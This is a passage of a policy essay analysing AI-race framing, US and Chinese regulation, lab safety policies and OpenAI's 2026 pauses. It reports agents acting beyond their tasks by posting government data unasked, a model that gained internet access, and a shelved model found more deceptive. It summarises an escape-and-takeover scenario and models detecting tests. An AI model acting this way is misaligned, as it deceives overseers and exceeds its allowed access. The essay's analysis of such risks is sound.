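These figures show that a lead is hard to extend, but they exaggerate how much it has shrunk, because a test can't show which country's best model is better once both answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month average gap suggests that the lead is short but repeatedly renewed. People who want to race could argue that a country must keep racing to hold such a lead. Abiri also concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, as believers in recursive self-improvement expect.

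The evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products in a supervised "sandbox", which cut authorisation time by 40%. Firms that finished testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

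The first two examples compare one kind of regulation with another, so they don't show that a regulated industry moves faster than an unregulated one. The firms that finished sandbox testing were also probably better than average before they started. Abiri also cites a figure that 57% of institutional investors see clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but it concerns digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, so it is weak evidence about AI.

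China's security assessments are the most relevant example, and they support both sides of the argument. China has required them for public chatbots since 2023, although American executives often imagine their Chinese rivals working without rules. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. This undermines the claim that America would be alone in restricting its AI companies. It also shows that a safety review can delay a release by half a year, which is nearly the whole of the American lead, although Baidu could presumably continue its research while it waited. Later Chinese models mostly cleared the process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

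According to Abiri, China has made its own regulation sacrifice. The draft of those 2023 rules would have required a licence before any release, which would have slowed companies down. The final version dropped that requirement, and Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry. The final version did keep rules that protect the Party, including security assessments and the requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values".

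Abiri tests the third assumption over three periods. In the near term, cheap AI makes disinformation and hacking easier, and the usual remedies, such as labels showing an image's origin, need legal backing because companies have been slow to adopt them voluntarily. Over the next few years, AI may help more people make biological weapons, and nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on the internet. In the longer term, a misaligned AGI might be impossible to correct after release. In each period, deregulation removes the tools a government would need to respond.

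The argument is strongest for biological weapons and AGI, where an American company's mistake could hurt Americans no matter which country is ahead. It is weaker for disinformation, because a Russian intelligence unit can use a model that American law doesn't cover, and many of the proposed remedies apply to social media platforms more than to AI labs. Abiri says little about the benefits of being ahead, such as Scott Bessent's point that a country under cyberattack needs a better model than its attacker. Abiri also handles some evidence carelessly, writing that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days when the source describes a leak of the original LLaMA in 2023. Meta released Llama 3's weights deliberately.

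The larger weakness is that few people openly defend the extreme version of the doctrine that Abiri attacks. Sam Altman's request for regulation that doesn't slow the labs down would still allow many safety rules. Deciding whether a rule meets that standard requires estimating how much it would slow American labs.

### What safety rules would cost America's lead

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander sympathises with the AI safety movement but accepts the premise of a race for the sake of argument. He considers three measures: California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act, and a federal law proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball. They mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report dangerous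 results to the government.

Alexander's arithmetic runs as follows:

1. America has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China.
2. Two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Suppose that a big company would need $25 million to do the same work.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the cost.
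4. People who work at AI labs told Alexander that delay, staff and complexity would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1%.
5. The next round of likely demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
6. If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a model 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8, times as large as China's best instead of 10 times.

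Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing gives a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, losing 2% of the advantage shortens the lead by three to six days. By comparison, the review window in Trump's June order lasts up to 30 days, though a lab can keep working during the review.

The result depends on guesses, especially the price of a training run. If a run cost $2.5 billion, the same rules might add 10% to the cost in the first round, and the lead would fall to about 9.1 times, which is still a small loss. The conclusion would reverse only if the rules were far more demanding than the ones Alexander considers, or the delay far longer than lab employees told him to expect.

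Chip exports matter much more. Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power that each country would add in 2026:

| What happens to advanced chips | Computing power America adds for each unit that China adds |
|---|---|
| No smuggling to China | 31 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 |
| America also allows direct sales of advanced chips | About 2 |

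Anyone concerned mainly with the size of the American lead would therefore care first about chips and very little about safety laws. Yet Sacks has fought safety rules while arguing for chip sales. Alexander concludes that people who do both are not thinking soberly about the race. That may be unfair to Sacks, who sees the race as a contest for market share, but it is fair to anyone who supports those sales while warning that the free world must reach AGI first.

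Alexander adds that some safety rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which matters if Chinese spies are trying to steal them. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A modest law now might also prevent a panicked, much more restrictive one after a disaster.

### The case against state rules

Opponents of these laws have better arguments than the one about China. Compliance is expensive, especially for small firms, which can't spread the cost of lawyers over millions of customers. Abiri admits that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and that some small banks stopped offering mortgages. Alexander accepts that Colorado's AI law might do similar damage. The law requires schools, hospitals and businesses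 that use AI in decisions to check the AI for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Some would respond by not using AI, and Alexander expects China to compete best in the everyday use of AI.

State laws can also multiply the cost. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for the other 49, whose residents never voted for them. If every state demanded its own $25 million set of tests, the total would be $1.25 billion, or 5% of a $25 billion training run. Most states would presumably accept a test done for California, so this is a worst case, but companies can reasonably prefer one national rule to hoping that fifty legislatures will cooperate.

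The third objection is that legislators may write rules before they understand the dangers. SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million, but at the rate Abiri gives for GPT-3, a model as capable as one that cost $100 million would cost about $10 million two years later, and the threshold would not cover it. The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar has the opposite problem, since its threshold covers models that companies have sold for years.

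These are good reasons for a national standard, exemptions for small firms and letting regulators update the details, but weaker reasons for having no rules at all. A ten-year ban on state regulation would itself have been a rule that legislators wrote before they understood the dangers, and a much harder one to correct. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to the biggest developers, so the small-business objection mostly concerns laws like Colorado's.

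### Whether the framing changed the outcome

All three objections would apply even if China had no AI industry. Companies used similar arguments about innovation against earlier rules for the internet, and Republicans have long preferred light regulation. So when a company cites China and then gets what it wanted, those older arguments and preferences may explain the result.

The timing of Trump's first move supports this view. He revoked Biden's order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released R1, and the Republican platform had promised to do so six months earlier. Sacks said that R1 had proved Trump right, but it gave the administration a good justification for a decision it had already made. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is also doubtful evidence for the power of the framing, because he gave other reasons and had a large local industry to consider.

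Cases where the race argument conflicted with commercial interests are more informative. In 2022 the argument prevailed over Nvidia's interests, which is hard to explain if race framing only ever serves powerful companies. But Nvidia later adopted its own version of the argument, in which America wins the race by selling chips abroad, and after about three years the administration let it sell the H200 to China.

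The moratorium failed even though much of the industry backed it and its supporters used the race argument. Senators who might have accepted a general claim about China were unwilling to tell parents and musicians in their own states that competing with China mattered more than protecting them. Race framing seems to work less well when the people who would be harmed are easy to identify and vote.

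Trump's cancelled signing in May 2026 is the clearest sign that race framing directly affected regulation. Trump himself gave America's lead in AI as the reason, and the order he eventually signed was weaker. But Sacks's objections may have been decisive, with the lead serving as the public explanation. The effect was also short-lived, since the government was forcing models off the market three weeks later.

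Race framing may have influenced the kind of regulation America has more than the amount. When officials see AI as part of a contest with China, they tend to see public rules for every developer as a handicap and to favor export controls, classified tests and the National Security Agency, which the president can use quickly and in secret. Trump's liking for executive power could also explain much of this pattern, and half a dozen cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The industry had often complained about unpredictable rules, yet by the end of June 2026 some in it were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

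## What race framing has done inside AI companies

Washington has left most decisions about the safety of frontier AI to the companies that build it. The largest labs make many of these decisions under voluntary safety policies. A typical policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stricter safeguards once a model has them. Several labs' policies also make some of these commitments depend on what rivals do.

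### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

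Under the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark was among the critics who responded to the clause. One weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Another is that being more protective than a careless rival is easy. If OpenAI's filters stopped 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 30% and still be more protective.

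The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal protects hardly anyone. But this reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, because a model that escapes from OpenAI's computers is a new danger however reckless the other lab has been. OpenAI's summary of the clause doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Google DeepMind similarly said, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

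Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, originally looked much firmer. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) spelled out what this meant for a model in training that became too capable for its current security: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a set of protections against misuse and theft.)

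In a footnote to the same version, Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own models would add little risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The first version had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the second, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Center for the Governance of AI.

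### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around the idea in that footnote. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic says it changed its safety pledge because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's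 *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what the company will do once someone has a "highly capable" model. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or could have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
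|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
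| Rivals are close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Under the first commitment, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it believes it is. Exaggerating how close a rival is could therefore lead it to end the delay.

The revision changed less than the headlines suggested, because the earlier footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards. It did change the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Uncertainty used to be a reason to stay strict, but now Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before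 the stricter commitments apply. Because labs are secretive, it may often lack that evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the revision as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned commitments that people had relied on. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to the mast. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the original promises.

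Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that a lab without a pause commitment is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing alarm because it is expensive, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies a release will attract less attention. But they had never thought a pause very likely, and they accept Anthropic's point that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a halt. On balance they prefer an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that the company wouldn't keep.

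That seems reasonable as a judgement about honesty, but the argument about risk has a serious problem. Suppose five labs each add a separate 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total of nearly 10%. If one stops, the total only falls to about 8%. Each lab can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, even while the total stays near 10%. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, for any risk report that relies heavily on such reasoning. The policy also requires Anthropic to explain what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund think a company that believes only collective action will work should lobby for stronger rules more energetically than Anthropic has.

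### Whether rivals follow a careful lab

Anthropic's policy was also supposed to influence other companies. Anthropic (2026) describes the hope as a "race to the top", the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. The process would go roughly like this:

1. A careful lab adopts a safeguard and shows that it can still sell a competitive model.
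2. It publishes the details, so that journalists, customers and its rivals' own staff can ask why the other labs haven't done the same.
3. The other labs adopt something similar to avoid looking reckless.
4. Legislators turn the common practice into law, which is easier once most companies already comply.

Anthropic says little about why rivals would take the third step, so the part about embarrassment is a guess. The theory requires the careful lab to stay near the frontier, because a rival is unlikely to copy a company that customers have abandoned. Someone who believes in a race to the top therefore also has a reason to keep up in the ordinary race.

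The record is good on paper. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. Some labs also introduced filters like Anthropic's against requests about biological weapons. The fourth step followed with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

It is harder to show that Anthropic caused this. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic credits the evaluator METR with introducing the general framework and says the policy helps it meet voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Other companies may have written policies because governments were asking for them. Anthropic probably gave those companies a useful template and made it harder to claim that the job was impossible.

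Having a safety policy also doesn't guarantee that a company will act carefully. In 2025 *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cited a late safety report from Google and shorter safety testing at OpenAI as signs that the race to the top wasn't working. That May, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant danger came mainly from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that insiders were unlikely to cause this.

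Companies can also imitate each other's exceptions. Anthropic broadened its footnote about rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its reservation in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. The three may have reached the same idea independently, since all faced the same competition. Still, a loophole looks more respectable when a lab with a reputation for caution adopts it. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to drop their own promises without adopting the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

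Anthropic says the policy made it develop better safeguards and encouraged similar standards elsewhere, but that the thresholds didn't produce the consensus it had hoped for. Tests for biological knowledge show why. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, newer models had replaced the ones tested. With evidence this uncertain, a company has trouble persuading competitors to take expensive precautions.

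### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In February 2026, it seemed very unlikely that any lab would stop on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI then slowed down several times in three months, although its own policy had made allowances for careless rivals a year earlier.

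On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety.

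The safety policy seems to have worked as intended here. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI slowed development in August when it suspected that it had one. It confirmed the suspicion on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards on 3 September, so the slowdown delayed it by weeks at most.

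In its next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved over the summer while searching government websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. If OpenAI's dates are right, the pause began five days before it was announced, so it looks less like a response to bad publicity.

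That week Trump, again citing the lead over China, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI, the country's best-known AI company, had already slowed down. It had a specific failure to fix, and Trump's statement had no obvious effect on it.

OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

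The rules also became stricter. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These would be modelled on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI acknowledged that the documents for AI training couldn't yet be as rigorous. By November OpenAI's frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

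Some of this has less flattering explanations. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position might welcome a pause in training if it could use the spare chips to serve customers. OpenAI was also under political pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentioned a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders alongside the August slowdown. But neither explanation fits the shelved model well, because OpenAI had already paid to train it and could have sold it.

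OpenAI says that the autumn pause set it back against competitors and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, which is about 5% of the seven-month gap that Epoch AI estimated between American and Chinese models, and shorter than the 30-day government review in Trump's June order. It shows that a leading lab can stop briefly without waiting for anyone else, which some executives had seemed to doubt. Anthropic's argument is about a lab that stops for months or years while its rivals continue, and no frontier lab has tried that.

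### Customers, shareholders and the race

OpenAI was losing a lot of money when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The missing October release may have contributed to the reported stagnation, but so may the shortage of computing power or competition from Anthropic.

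A company with losses that large depends on investors who expect later models to earn far more. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Anthropic went public first, selling about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, which investors either didn't mind or didn't think would happen.

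Shareholders who paid for rapid growth will probably object to a long pause, but they also have reasons to want some caution. The government's June ban cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its two best models. An accident that brought lawsuits or a longer ban would cost more than a delayed release.

So far there is little direct evidence that investors have changed a particular safety decision. Anthropic weakened its pledge nine months before the share sale and gave reasons other than investor pressure. OpenAI made its most cautious decisions when it badly needed revenue. But private investors can apply pressure too, and Anthropic has answered to public shareholders only since November.

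Labs would compete for customers and capital even if nobody had ever called AI a race, so they would probably have written something like the clauses about rivals anyway. The wording supports this, because neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's mentions China, and a careless American lab could trigger them as easily as a Chinese one. Companies also relax rules without citing rivals. In the same update that introduced its competitor clause, OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuasion and disinformation out of the Preparedness Framework, saying that it would handle persuasion through its other policies.

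Race framing contributes more to how the companies justify these decisions. A carmaker that gave up crash tests because a competitor had done so would be admitting that it put sales first. Anthropic says instead that the world would be less safe if responsible developers fell behind. This may well be true, but it depends on the central claim of race framing, that it matters a great deal who is in front. If it does, a delay that would hurt the company would also hurt the public, and carrying on becomes the responsible choice. To check this argument, an outsider would need to know how much of Anthropic's safety research depends on having a frontier model, and how much safer the industry is because Anthropic is near the front.

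Race talk in Washington may also have affected the labs indirectly. Anthropic lists "an anti-regulatory political climate" among the reasons for its revision, and says that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Talk of China may have helped to delay federal rules that would have bound every American lab, though this is uncertain because race framing has had mixed effects on regulation. Without such rules, each lab faced rivals that were free to be careless, and each could cite those rivals as a reason to promise less.

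A federal law that imposed the same safeguards on every American lab would help show how much of the labs' behaviour comes from competition with one another and how much from the race with China. If the labs mainly fear losing customers to one another, they should then be willing to make firm promises again. If they still insisted on exceptions because of foreign rivals, the race with China would explain more of their behaviour than it appears to now.

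## Shared danger, deterrence and other replacements for the race

Labs cite careless rivals when they make weaker safety commitments, and officials cite China when they resist rules. Both arguments assume that it matters a great deal who is ahead. Some critics of that assumption say that nobody can win the race. Others see a common threat that calls for a treaty, and still others want each country to deter the other from trying to win. Some researchers outside the safety field think AI is an ordinary technology with no finish line.

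### A race that nobody can win

Max Tegmark supplied the best-known slogan when he said, "This AGI race isn't an arms race; it's a suicide race," as quoted in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He had already called the contest between nations a suicide race in an essay the year before (Tegmark, 2023), and he returned to the idea when a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argues that AGI would lead to recursive self-improvement and that nobody knows how to control the result, so whoever built it first would lose control along with everyone else.

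Tegmark told Euronews (2024) that American companies really are in an arms race with one another, and that national safety standards are the only way to stop it. He would restrict AGI as governments restrict human cloning and bioweapons. He wants "Tool AI" instead, powerful systems that do what people ask in fields such as science, healthcare and defence, so a country that gave up AGI would keep many of the benefits. But it is hard to draw the line between the two, because a coding agent, which most people would call a tool, can also do AI research.

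Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the claim most starkly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Spectator recounts its main scenario, in which an AI called Sable runs on 200,000 chips and hides its thoughts from its engineers. It escapes, gathers human followers, funds organised crime and sets up a bioweapons laboratory in a remote barn. The scenario can show how a takeover might happen, but not how likely it is. Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026).

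The case against racing doesn't need so much certainty. Matthew Rendall and his co-authors, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that none of their scenarios is inevitable, but argue that a race would still expose the United States to three dangers, of which only the last is new.

The first danger is losing. At most one country can win, and it may not be America. This is a weak argument on its own, because someone afraid of losing may decide to race faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew that conclusion, and he added that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lot would have to go right. America would have to reach superintelligence before China started a war to prevent it, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting a safety regime or disarm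 it without unbearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and not use the technology to set up a dictatorship at home.

The second danger is war. A race would speed up military AI and give leaders less time to think in a crisis, so a nuclear power that was losing ground might let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A country might also strike first if it expected that its rival would be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. Rendall and colleagues admit that a preventive war may be unlikely, since leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't risk a nuclear exchange over a data centre. But they point out that the same complacency could make leaders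 underestimate the danger of an AI that nobody controls.

Loss of control is the third danger. Developers reward a model for behaving well, but this doesn't tell them why it does so. Many different goals could produce the same conduct in training and different conduct later, and frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. A model with the wrong goal wouldn't have to hate people to harm them. Stephen Hawking compared people in that position to ants whose anthill will be flooded by a hydroelectric project.

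A race makes this worse by leaving less time for safety research and encouraging secrecy. It also adds to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party decides for everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%.

### Why winning might not bring safety

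Supporters of racing often answer that the winner can make AI safe by solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, explains why that might not be enough. A group in control of a perfectly obedient AGI could use it to seize power, or a rival could start a war to stop the group. Rapid change could break one institution after another, or people could gradually hand decisions over to AI because competitors who did so were doing better. Better engineering alone solves none of these problems. They also require laws, agreements and trust, which take time to build.

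Racing would slow alignment research too. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaced it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume, then correct them twice. Each number is one country's payoff, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| What happens | Case for racing | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that a lead is decisive |
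|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum correctly conclude that this is no longer true in the last column, but only because racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back (3 each). Racing is still better if the rival races (1 against 0), so it is never the worse choice, and the table can't show that it is against a country's interests.

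Their case depends instead on the claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is in that position. Their table also omits the possibility that extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory. Including it would bring their payoffs closer to Katja Grace's, in which racing can be a losing move even for a selfish player.

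### A common threat and a treaty

If each country would hold back only when the other did, the two could agree to hold back together. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would have governments destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* also considers milder agreements, such as compulsory safety tests and monitoring for dangerous abilities. In September 2026 a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement that falls far short of a treaty. Tegmark's institute responded by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

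Most treaty proposals borrow from nuclear history, some of which is discouraging. Hatz's review describes a brief period after 1944 when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive. The American Baruch Plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials for atomic weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Chinese government could see a freeze on AI the same way if it came while American models were seven months ahead.

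The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better. One study in Hatz's review argues that it became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. According to the same study, America and China are unlikely to reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what a stable balance would look like.

Verification is harder for AI than for missiles, though not hopeless. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and satellites can spot large data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that cameras that reveal tampering could show whether declared chips are still in place, and that a chip could report its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. AI inspectors, an idea the paper calls speculative, might one day read a lab's code and report only whether it complied,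 without revealing its secrets.

Chips are therefore a reasonable match for uranium, but algorithms have no nuclear equivalent. If training costs kept falling about tenfold every two years, as they did for models like GPT-3, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 to train in six years. A chip treaty could gain valuable time, but its inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller projects.

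Enforcement is another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium without verification would be "toothless", because militaries want the abilities it would forbid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that penalties could outweigh the gains from cheating. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but acknowledge there are few concrete proposals.

Sharing safety research demands less trust. During the cold war the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think the same applies to AI. But Hatz cites research showing that more complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share, because explaining it could reveal military secrets. Sharing a method for controlling a frontier model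 might similarly reveal how the lab built the model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* tries to make the rivalry safer without ending it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, but both of his co-authors had done much to promote the race. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that warned Americans about China's progress, and Alexandr Wang had taken out his "AI War" advertisement less than two months before the paper appeared. They still want America to build its own chips and AI-enabled weapons, but they want to prevent any one country from trying to dominate all the others.

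Their proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, every other country is at its mercy. A government therefore has a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a rival that expects this should not start. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks:

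1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage a training run, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power station.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists, because data centres are so exposed. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments place data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack.

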